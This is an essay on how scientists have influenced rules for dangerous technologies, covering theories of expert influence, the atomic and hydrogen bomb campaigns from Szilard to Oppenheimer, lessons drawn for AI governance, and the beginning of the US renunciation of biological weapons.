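# When scientists shape the rules for dangerous technologies, from the atomic bomb to AI

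## How scientists influence a rule, and how to tell whether they did

Scientists who study or build a dangerous technology often understand the danger before anyone in government does, and some try to turn that knowledge into rules, with mixed results. Chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light, and governments later phased out the gases. In 1949 the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against building the hydrogen bomb, but the United States built it.

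Leverage is the ability to change a rule's terms, whether it exists or whether anyone enforces it, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the outcome alone does not show how much the scientists mattered. Governments may have had their own reasons to give up CFCs, for example, and scholars still argue over whether scientists or the chemical industry did more to produce the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricts CFCs.

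### What scientists can change

Scientists can get officials to consider a rule about a danger. They can shape the rule's text, which determines what activities it covers and how strict it is. Later they can affect whether the rule lasts and whether people obey it, for instance by reporting breaches or quietly continuing the forbidden work.

Success at one of these points does not guarantee success at the next. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, surveyed campaigns by AI researchers and judged that they had put autonomous weapons firmly on the international agenda but had not obtained a ban. Observers can also easily look for influence at the wrong moment. The political scientist Andreas Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, imagines a European directive that passes with hardly any lobbying because interest groups had already shaped its contents before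 the European Commission approved the proposal. An observer might wrongly conclude that the groups were powerless.

The rules themselves come in several kinds, and they differ most in who enforces them.

| Kind of rule | What it is | Who enforces it | Who can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional norm | A standard of conduct that people in a field expect of one another | Colleagues, through approval and disapproval, with no legal penalty | Anyone who can do without colleagues' good opinion |
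| Moratorium | An agreed or ordered temporary halt to a kind of work | Colleagues if the halt is voluntary; a government or funder if it is binding | Depends on who called the halt |
| Funding condition | A requirement that comes with a grant | The funder, by withholding money | Researchers with money from elsewhere |
| Statute | A law that a legislature passes | Regulators, police and courts | People and firms outside the country |
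| Treaty | A binding agreement between states | Each state at home; other states through inspection, trade measures or diplomatic pressure | States that do not join |

These kinds of rule overlap. A moratorium is a rule with an expected end, and it can take the form of a norm, a funding condition or a law. Legal force doesn't guarantee that a rule works. A norm can stop a line of research altogether if everyone capable of doing the work shares it, while a treaty without inspections may stop very little. A particular weakness of treaties is that no central authority above states can make them protect the environment, which is the starting point of *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 1994).

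### Expert authority

Scientists have two main sources of influence over a rule. One is expert authority, which they have when decision-makers believe them about facts the decision-makers cannot judge for themselves. The other is control of the work, which they have when they can stop, delay or refuse to do the risky activity.

The best-known theory of expert authority comes from the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas defined an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" who also have an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policy in that domain needs. The members share four things:

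1. values, which give them a reason to act;
2. causal beliefs about which practices produce the problem and how different policies would change the result;
3. tests of validity, meaning standards for weighing evidence and deciding what counts as knowledge in their field;
4. a policy aim, to which they direct their expertise in the conviction that human welfare will gain.

This combination distinguishes an epistemic community from similar groups. Lobbies and protest movements share values but lack a common body of causal knowledge. A profession has the knowledge but not the common values, so economists as a whole are only a profession, while Keynesians among them could form an epistemic community. Haas also expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if their causal beliefs collapsed, whereas an interest group would stay in it. His definition does not require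 the experts to be right. He was studying their political influence, and he wrote that they supply agreed knowledge but not necessarily truth.

Haas claimed that uncertainty makes governments turn to these groups. A government that hears of a threat to the ozone layer, for example, cannot work out its own interest, because it does not know how bad the damage will be or whether cutting its own emissions would help if other countries did not cut theirs. Officials therefore ask specialists, who help the government see its interest by explaining causes and likely consequences. The specialists also dismiss some policies as unworkable, which narrows the choice before any politician makes it. If some of them then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the original alarm.

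In Haas's account, how far states follow experts still depends on the distribution of power among states. When the evidence is ambiguous and the experts are divided, a proposal's political merits tend to count for more than its technical ones. Haas also reported that earlier studies of American science policy had found that scientists had slight and short-lived effects at best. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, treated influence as a matter of degree and proposed that more cohesive expert communities are likely to achieve more. Cross's other conditions for success, as Belfield lists them, include an uncertain and prominent issue, access to decision-makers, good quantitative data, and an early or technical stage of policymaking. These conditions are hypotheses that rest mostly on studies of single cases.

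### Control of the work

Scientists can refuse to do dangerous work without persuading anyone. Belfield describes this position using a definition of bargaining power from labour economics, the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree while avoiding or absorbing one's own. Employees with scarce skills have a good deal of this power. They can leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. The possibility that they will leave gives their demands force.

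This control over the work lasts only while few people have the skill or equipment to do it, so it shrinks as knowledge spreads. If ten laboratories can perform an experiment and nine refuse, the tenth can still do it. Cross notes that experts lose their authority with decision-makers if their policy goals seem to come from something other than their expertise, so a scientist whose career or company stands to gain from a rule starts at a disadvantage. The same people can have both control and authority, and they may have to choose which to use. Researchers who resign in protest give up their control over a project and hope that the public will listen to them instead.

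### Explanations that give scientists less credit

Expert knowledge is one of several things that could produce a rule. *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996) sorts theories of how states set up lasting international arrangements into the three schools named in its title. Scientists are central only to the school that stresses knowledge.

The simplest alternative explanation is that governments act when acting is cheap or serves their interests. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta classify states by how vulnerable they are to a problem and how much it would cost them to fix it. Vulnerable states with low costs push for strict rules, and states with high costs and little vulnerability try to delay them. On this view, scientists can be vocal and correct and still change nothing until a substitute comes on the market. The scheme does not fit every country: West Germany, a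 predicted laggard, and the United States, a predicted waverer, both ended up supporting large reductions. Scientific influence might explain such gaps between a state's apparent interests and its conduct, but so might changes in cost or domestic politics. Interests and knowledge can also work together. Epstein, Pérez and colleagues, in *Governing the Invisible Commons*, attribute the success of the ozone treaty partly to the small number of producers and the availability of substitutes, and partly to advances in scientific knowledge.

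Another possibility is that governments act after a shock, such as an accident, a scandal or a frightening discovery, and would have done so whoever was advising them. Haas accepts much of this, arguing that officials often need a crisis before they abandon their habits and look for advice. But he adds that scientists sometimes cause the shock, when their findings reach the news and alarm the public. A shock also leaves open what the rule should say. Officials who must act quickly are likely to use an existing proposal, so scientists who had one ready could shape the text of a rule even if a disaster prompted it.

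On the most skeptical account, politicians decide first and then find scientists to justify the decision. Haas writes that leaders may seek advice to legitimize a policy they already want, leave the experts to work out the details, and blame them if it goes wrong. Leaders may also use scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait. But he allows that experts recruited as cover may move the policy in a direction the politicians had not planned.

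David Toke, a critic of the theory, complained more broadly that Haas gives experts too much credit for changing how decision-makers see their interests, and interest groups and social movements too little. Dunlop replied in *Epistemic Communities*, conceding that the relationship between expert communities and other groups is a real problem for the theory but rejecting his charge that it treats experts as superior. Toke's point matters whenever campaigners and scientists asked for the same thing at the same time.

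### Testing for influence

Political scientists have struggled for decades to tell whether someone has influenced a rule. Vannoni (2026), in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models*, calls influence the Higgs boson of social research and counts tens of competing definitions. Three checks are the most useful in practice.

The simplest method is to compare what the scientists proposed with what the final text says, which Dür calls measuring preference attainment. It catches influence that left no other trace, such as persuasion in a private conversation, but it tends to overstate influence because a group can get what it wanted for unrelated reasons. It can also understate influence. One version that Dür describes compares actors in pairs and gives a point to whichever stood closer to the outcome. Suppose that 0 means no restriction and 100 means a complete ban. Scientists ask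 for 100, manufacturers want 10, and the government settles on 50. The manufacturers win the comparison because they are 40 points from the outcome and the scientists are 50. The score is the same whether the government would otherwise have chosen 10, in which case the scientists moved the rule by 40 points, or would have chosen 50 anyway, in which case they had no effect.

The order of events gives a second check. Researchers who trace a decision step by step look at when the scientists spoke, who heard them, and what officials did next. A minister who had approved a policy before the expert committee first met did not get the idea from the committee. Dür thinks this method tends to understate influence, since much of the evidence is hidden from researchers and a gap in it can look like proof that the scientists had no effect. Interviews do not reliably fill the gap, because lobbyists like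 to claim successes, officials like to deny that anyone swayed them, and both remember events as neater than they were. Scientists' memoirs can be unreliable for the same reasons.

Another test of influence is to ask what decision-makers would have done without the scientists. Haas recommends identifying credible alternatives that the experts' involvement ruled out, and comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, as well as the periods before and after their involvement. If a government with no organised scientists adopted the same rule in the same year, the scientists elsewhere probably mattered less than they thought. These comparisons are always imperfect, because countries differ in other ways and scientists in one country follow events in others, so any conclusion about a single case is a judgement of likelihood.

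None of the three checks counts meetings, signatures or speeches. Andresen and Gulbrandsen, writing about environmental organisations, note that studies have often confused influence with access, activity or resources. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, count a group as influential only if it intentionally passed on information and negotiators behaved differently as a result. That standard suits expert authority well but is too narrow for control of the work, where a refusal can change the outcome without passing on any information. Dür's notion of structural power fits control of the work better. Officials sometimes adjust policy simply because of what firms might do with their investments, and a government may likewise adjust its plans because of what scientists might refuse to do.

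### Five questions for every case

The theories and the rival explanations point to a short set of facts worth establishing each time.

1. Who controlled the work? If a handful of scientists could halt it by refusing, they had leverage whether or not officials listened. If an army or a company could hire others, a refusal was mainly a protest.
2. How united were the experts? Open disagreement lets a government pick the advice it prefers. Unity can also be a symptom of an easy question, so it matters whether the scientists agreed from the start or had to be won over by evidence.
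3. Who bore the cost of the rule? Industries resist rules that cost them a market. When the scientists themselves pay, by giving up experiments or careers, fewer powerful people have a reason to object.
4. What access did they have to the people who decided? A seat on an official committee, a personal link to a minister and an open letter are very different things, though each gives only an opportunity.
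5. Who enforced the result? A rule that depends on colleagues' disapproval may hold in a small field and fail once outsiders can do the work.

### Famous cases are not a random sample

The cases that historians and political scientists know best usually became famous for a dramatic success or fight. Dür points out that case studies tend to focus on especially contentious decisions, which attract the most public attention. Cross found that most research on epistemic communities examined single cases, and notes that one sceptic, Anthony Zito, deliberately chose an easy test for the theory when he studied European policy on acid rain.

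Books seldom mention scientists who warned of a danger and were ignored, which makes influence look more common than it is. They also miss scientists who settled a matter quietly with a regulator before any dispute arose, which makes it look less common. Conditions that seem to explain success are especially hard to judge from such cases. If the experts were united in nearly every famous victory, that means little without knowing how often united experts lost. Well-documented cases can show that scientists sometimes change a rule, and by what steps, but not how likely they are to succeed. Known defeats, such as the one over the hydrogen bomb, help correct the picture, though a defeat that people still discuss more than seventy years later is also unusual.

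## The atomic bomb and the scientists who built it

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that neutrons could split uranium, which physicists soon named fission. Fission releases energy, and if each split nucleus also releases more than one neutron that goes on to split another, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction, which could run a power station if slow or destroy a city if fast. Over the next fifteen years, physicists who worked on fission tried to keep the first results secret, stop a surprise atomic attack on Japan, keep atomic energy out of Army control and prevent the hydrogen bomb. They partly succeeded on secrecy and Army control, but failed to stop the attack or the hydrogen bomb.

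### Keeping fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany in 1933, thought of the nuclear chain reaction five years before anyone knew of fission. He patented the idea in Britain in 1934 and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. According to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists were unenthusiastic because they thought the reaction unworkable, suspected Szilard of wanting money and considered secrecy foreign to science. Their doubts about the physics had some basis. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that the patent relied on a nuclear process nobody then knew to exist, and that colleagues were perhaps accurate in seeing Szilard as a kind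 of crank.

Szilard heard about fission in New York in January 1939 and went to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi's answer to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and believed that caution meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard believed that it meant assuming the worst. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on fission, to warn him that a cable proposing secrecy might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published its discovery that fission releases neutrons.

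The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed to delay publication. Fermi disliked the idea but gave way to the majority and asked the journal to wait. Szilard's friends then won promises of support from two prominent British physicists. Niels Bohr agreed to ask his institute in Copenhagen to hold back its papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* also joined. At the end of March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee, cabled the full scheme to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record who was first but delay printing, and manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

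Joliot-Curie refused, partly because he believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His group also doubted that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If rivals published first, the group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which it thought was much closer than a bomb. They also expected copies of private papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American news service had wrongly reported that a group in Washington had made the same discovery, so the secret seemed to be out already. Weart thinks that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the plan more believable.

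On 22 April 1939 the journal *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. One of them warned the British government, and others wrote to the German education ministry and War Office. Weart concludes that the paper prompted official research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Silence probably would not have lasted long, since Germans had discovered fission and, according to a history from the National Academies, scientists around the world had soon published almost a hundred articles on it.

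Secrecy took hold a year later. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but American journals still printed fission research. Szilard turned to a government committee on uranium, which he and Albert Einstein had prompted President Roosevelt to set up. At one of its meetings in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He then persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that, unknown to Turner, described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later called plutonium. At Columbia, the physicist George Pegram asked Fermi to keep quiet about how few neutrons carbon absorbs.

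Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, turned these private favours into a system. Through the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, he wrote to journal editors in 1940 and proposed that they send every fission paper to a committee of physicists before printing it. The committee read papers by post, released the harmless ones and showed the rest only to a limited group. Breit offered to have authors' papers eventually published with the original date. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee was censoring all American fission research without government involvement. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis".

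Breit asked for much the same thing as Szilard had, but by then German troops were overrunning France, and the request came from a respected institution. Nearly every important American physics paper also went through one journal, and the foreign laboratories most likely to publish anyway had already stopped publishing because of the war.

The carbon measurement may have been the most valuable secret. Later in 1940 German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons to be useful in a reactor, so they tried to use deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. The American measurement could have corrected them. Katja Grace, who interviewed Wellerstein, was more guarded in her case study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that Szilard probably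 slowed the German project but that this may have made little difference, since the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution, because the physicists' own screening of papers gradually became the Army's secrecy regime. The founders had expected the secrecy to be temporary.

### The race with Germany

Withholding a paper is a small use of scientists' control over their work, and refusing to do the research would have been a much larger one. Szilard and his friends instead urged Washington to fund the research because they were afraid that Germany would get the bomb first.

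The scientists' urging probably mattered less than popular histories suggest. The uranium committee funded small experiments, and by about 1941 American officials thought a bomb was too difficult to be worth the effort. British scientists then concluded that the United States could build one, and an emissary persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, of this. Bush took over the work and moved it towards production in late 1942, when it became the Army's Manhattan Project. Wellerstein doubts that the project's timing would have changed if Einstein had never written to Roosevelt, and MIRI reports a similar conclusion from Grace's study.

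A collective refusal by the refugee physicists might have seriously delayed the bomb. In August 1940 an Army intelligence officer advised against employing either Fermi or Szilard on secret work, and a writer in The New York Review of Books judged that the bomb would not have been built if officials had listened. But a refusal made sense only to someone who believed that Germany would not build a bomb either. In 1942 Germany decided against a project on the American scale, according to *Are you really in a race?*, but the Americans did not know that. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up, and the work continued without him. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the scientists' main reason not to refuse, but by then the Army had its plants and was close to having a bomb, so the scientists had lost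 most of their control.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, a group of officials advising on atomic energy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning (Nuclear Museum, *The Franck Report*, 2017). Arthur Compton, a physicist who advised the committee, then briefed his staff at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. According to the CERN Courier, the scientists there had largely solved their main problems and had begun to discuss the post-war world. Seven of them, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, wrote a response within days.

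Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, reasoned mainly about the arms race that would follow the war. They argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years because the basic science was common knowledge, that a monopoly on uranium was unlikely, and that having more bombs would not remove an enemy's temptation to strike first. Safety therefore depended on an international agreement, and a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that agreement needed. They proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It could then use the bomb on Japan if the United Nations and American opinion approved. Even if an arms race was inevitable, they argued, the United States should delay its start and extend its own lead. They expected other nations to need three or four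 years to catch up, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Franck took the paper to Washington on 12 June. Four days later, a panel of scientists advising the Interim Committee gave what amounted to a reply. Its members were Compton, Lawrence, Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they acknowledged that their colleagues disagreed, but wrote that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon beforehand. They also disclaimed any special competence in political or military questions, although they had just given advice on one. On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its view, according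 to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*.

Szilard then tried to reach Truman with a petition. His first draft, which asked the president not to use the bomb in that phase of the war, drew 59 signatures, and he softened it to attract more. Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The Chicago version carries 70 names, including Szilard's. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where scientists prepared plutonium, at least 67 signed a separate text that asked for a demonstration. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest, one of the Oak Ridge signers, counted about 152 signers of three versions in the National Archives. Nobody circulated the petition at Los Alamos. Teller had meant to, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it.

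The petition never reached the president. Szilard gave it to Compton on 19 July, and Compton passed it to the Army. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent it to the office of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, on 1 August. Stimson was back from Europe by then, but Truman was still abroad, and Stimson's office put the petition in the secret file. An Army captain explained in 1946 that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that scientists had been able to speak through Oppenheimer's panel.

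Groves's deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, had also told him that scientific opinion supported the Army, citing a poll at Chicago. Fifteen percent of those polled wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily. Another 46 percent wanted a military demonstration in Japan and then a new chance to surrender before full use. Nichols added the two figures and later described the total as 61 percent for military use against Japan. But Gest notes that 72 percent favoured a demonstration in either Japan or the United States before combat use. Because the experts were divided and the question was ambiguous, each side could claim a majority.

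The order of events is strong evidence that the scientists did not influence the decision to use the bomb. The Interim Committee had made its recommendation before Franck's group met, and Truman later told an adviser that he had considered a demonstration and decided that it would not be enough. Better delivery of the petition would therefore probably have changed little. Signing it hurt some scientists' careers. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), few signers went on working in the weapons industry, many because they could not get security clearance and others because they objected to the work.

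### The campaign for civilian control

The scientists did much better once the bomb was public. On 3 October 1945 Truman called for quick passage of the May–Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a commission with sweeping powers. According to Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill*, the penalties for breaking the bill's secrecy rules were ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Groves, Bush and James Conant, another senior science administrator, testified for the bill. Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer thought it acceptable, but many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge believed it would keep nuclear research under military control in peacetime.

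Most of the protesters were young and had no official position. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) found that only six of the 23 delegates in their new federation's Washington office that November were 35 or older. They testified to Congress, wrote to its members, lectured to citizens' groups and appeared constantly in newspapers and on the radio. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that protests had flooded the House committee and that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's secrecy rules to force a showdown. The federation had a small office and one secretary. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, a large trade union federation and the Farm Bureau among the federation's allies.

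Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the bill with a parliamentary manoeuvre, and by the end of the year Truman had withdrawn his support. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator, introduced a replacement on 20 December. *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, likens it to something the scientists would have written. Congress passed a revised version, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It transferred control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission with five full-time members.

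The scientists lost ground as the bill moved through Congress. Relations with the Soviet Union were worsening, and news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946. The final Act set heavy penalties for disclosing nuclear secrets, including death in some cases where the offender meant to harm the United States. It also created a military liaison committee and allowed the military to make atomic weapons with the president's approval. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied in Washington, complained that the commission had to give the committee all its information while the committee did not have to open its own files. "The bill is terrible but not as bad as it might have been," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

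The defeat of the May–Johnson bill is the best evidence of the physicists' influence. The bill had the support of the president, the Army and the most famous scientists in government, and organised opposition came first from the laboratories. But the physicists were not the only cause, since Vandenberg had his own reasons to delay and McMahon saw a chance to make his name. The scientists also had more influence over who would run atomic energy than over secrecy, where the final law was close to what they had set out to prevent. Even civilian custody of the weapons did not last. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the commission kept almost the whole stockpile under Truman, but the military gained custody of nearly all of it from Eisenhower's presidency onwards.

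### The failure of international control

The scientists wanted an international agreement even more than they wanted civilian control at home. In March 1946 a group of consultants that included Oppenheimer produced a plan for the State Department, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report after the two officials who led the work. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium supplies and run every dangerous plant, leaving harmless activities to individual countries. Because no nation could have its own uranium mine or dangerous plant, inspectors would not have to judge whether one was being used for peaceful purposes.

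Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and under his version the United States would give up its bombs only once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. The talks stalled within months and were deadlocked by 1948.

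*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, some of which examine this failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Baruch's changes made the plan harder to accept, but the original version would probably have failed too, because Stalin was already building his own bomb. The lobbying that had worked on Congress could not influence the Soviet government. Drueding writes that the scientists wanted international control more than any other goal but understood least how to pursue it.

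### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

The 1946 Act gave the commission a General Advisory Committee of scientists, and Oppenheimer became its chairman. In October 1949, weeks after news of the Soviet test, the commission asked the committee whether to launch an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Such a weapon uses a fission bomb to heat hydrogen until its nuclei fuse, and designers can make it almost as powerful as they like.

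In October 1949, all eight members present at a meeting of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee advised against an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They gave a concentrated effort a better than even chance of success within five years, but objected that a weapon of unlimited size would be useful mainly for killing civilians. They recommended making more fission weapons instead. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing" but linked American restraint to a proposed international pledge not to develop it. They argued that other countries could detect a test that broke the pledge, and that American fission bombs would be an adequate response.

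The commission itself then split three to two against the programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, Teller and Lawrence wanted it, as did McMahon, who had been the scientists' ally in 1946 and now chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. Truman asked three senior officials for advice. When they met, he reportedly asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and ended the discussion in a few minutes. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work on the bomb would continue.

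The advisers had better access than the petitioners of 1945, but their advice was secret, so they could not use the tactics that had defeated the May–Johnson bill. Twelve physicists publicly asked the government to promise not to use the hydrogen bomb first, but only after Truman's announcement. Scientists also failed to control the work itself. Hans Bethe, a leading theorist, at first declined to work on the bomb but later joined the project. Los Alamos found a workable design in 1951, and in November 1952 the United States detonated a hydrogen device about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. *Atomic Shield*, the official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes this test and the founding of a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, a project of Teller and Lawrence.

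In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, citing his past associations with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-man board voted two to one against restoring it (McMillan, 2018, *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). The majority found him loyal but called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. In June 1954 the commissioners confirmed the decision by four to one, basing it on his character and associations rather than his advice. The clearance would have expired the next day anyway, so the ruling mainly served to warn other advisers of what could happen to them. The US Secretary of Energy annulled the decision in 2022.

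### When the scientists had most leverage

Scientists are often said to have the most leverage before a dangerous technology works, but in this case that was true only of their control over the work. In early 1939 only the groups in Paris and New York were carrying out the key neutron experiment, so a few people could have hidden the result for a time, although one unwilling group was enough to break the agreement on secrecy. Scientists had hardly any expert authority at that point, since not even Fermi thought a bomb likely.

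The scientists had the most authority in the year after Hiroshima, when they won their only major law. The bomb had proved them right, the public wanted explanations that few other people could give, and the scientists could finally speak openly. They lacked these advantages between 1942 and 1945, when the Army controlled the project and secrecy kept them from the public. Part of the bomb's political effect came from the shock of Hiroshima, a bombing the scientists had tried to prevent.

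Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis go further and argue that the Manhattan Project scientists failed to influence decisions. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, agreed with them that influence requires a good understanding of the institutions involved, but was not fully convinced that only decision-makers have reliable influence. Civilian control is a counterexample to the stronger claim. High office also had its limits. Bush had more power over the bomb project than any other scientist and used it to start production, but his lobbying for international control failed.

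### Comparing AI with nuclear history

Writers on AI governance often compare AI with the atomic bomb. The works that Hatz reviewed give several reasons for the comparison. Both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. In both cases, some researchers raised the alarm before the worst dangers had appeared. Critics of the comparison reply that a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device that depends on rare physical materials, while AI is general-purpose software that is easy to copy and hard to monitor. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments took over the bomb early. There is also no shared view of AI's dangers comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima.

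Hatz thinks these objections miss much of the point, because writers do more with nuclear history than copy its institutions. They also draw on it for concepts such as deterrence, examples of what failed, and evidence that governments once seriously considered radical ideas such as international ownership of a technology. On that view, the differences between nuclear technology and AI can also be instructive. For instance, the International Atomic Energy Agency has had difficulties with enforcement even though it inspects physical materials, which is a warning to anyone who wants a similar agency for software. Some authors conclude that governments should control advanced computer chips instead, since chips are physical and few firms make them.

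The bomb's lesson about secrecy is disputed. Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI developers cannot count on secrecy to give them time for safety work just before they build a very powerful system. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs. Szilard's campaign offers some support for secrecy, since withholding the carbon result may have helped. But Breit's censorship depended on a small field, one dominant journal and a world war, and AI research today is neither a small field nor dominated by one journal.

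The comparison is more useful for judging how scientists behave in a race. The physicists worked on the bomb because they believed Germany was close behind, but they had no reliable way to check. An AI researcher who justifies risky work by pointing to a competitor needs to ask how good the evidence about that competitor is, and whether anyone will stop if it turns out to be wrong. The Army's ability to classify a petition and file it away is less applicable to AI, because employees of AI companies have published open letters. All of these lessons rest on a single history, and nobody can know how it would have gone with a different reply from Paris or a different president.

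## The renunciation of biological weapons

Biological weapons deliberately spread disease, using microbes or the poisons that living things make. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use them and would destroy its stocks. Twenty years earlier the government had overruled its scientific advisers and built the hydrogen bomb, but this time it gave up weapons it already had. A treaty followed in 1972. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had campaigned for a change of policy since 1963, but his share of the credit is disputed because by 1969 most of the officials who reviewed the programme also saw little use for the weapons.

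### Early advice and the scientists' petition

Meselson spent the summer of 1963 as a consultant to the new federal Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to *Matthew Meselson and the United States Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974), the agency assigned him to European nuclear defence. He doubted he could contribute much in one summer, so he switched to chemical and biological warfare, which no civilian agency had seriously reviewed. Officials gave him secret papers, and the Army showed him round Fort Detrick, its biological warfare centre in Maryland.

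Meselson concluded that biological weapons were not worth having for the United States. Nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Germs were cheap and best suited to surprise attacks on cities, so developing them would put mass killing within reach of small states and terrorists. They were poor battlefield weapons because victims take a day or more to fall ill. The best defences were masks and clean air, and developing those did not require making germ weapons.

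His report ended up "filed away someplace and probably forgotten". He had included secret information to give it authority, and later thought this had kept it from circulating. Officials considered a ban without his prompting. According to a secret memo from about 1963 in the Meselson CBW Archive, a Harvard collection on chemical and biological warfare (CBW), the Secretary of State had asked the agency to study one.

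For three years Meselson avoided publicity, fearing that it would interest other countries in the weapons. He changed his mind in 1966, when American forces were using tear gas in Vietnam and spraying about a million acres a year with herbicides. He reasoned that the United States was already drawing more attention to such weapons than any critic could. He and a Harvard colleague, John Edsall, drafted a petition to President Johnson. They approached politically moderate scientists first, expecting liberals to follow. By December, *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers* (Kramer, 1966) reported more than 5,000 signatures. One editorial in the Meselson CBW Archive welcomed the request for a government study but complained that the petition had announced some of the findings in advance.

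Scientists inside the government were already making some of the same arguments. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints a December 1966 memo in which Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, passed on the views of the President's Science Advisory Committee. The committee wanted a public promise not to use biological weapons first. It knew of no scenario in which the weapons seemed to have significant military value, and it considered the risks of large-scale use impossible to predict. Hornig added that an early statement would make the coming petition easier to handle.

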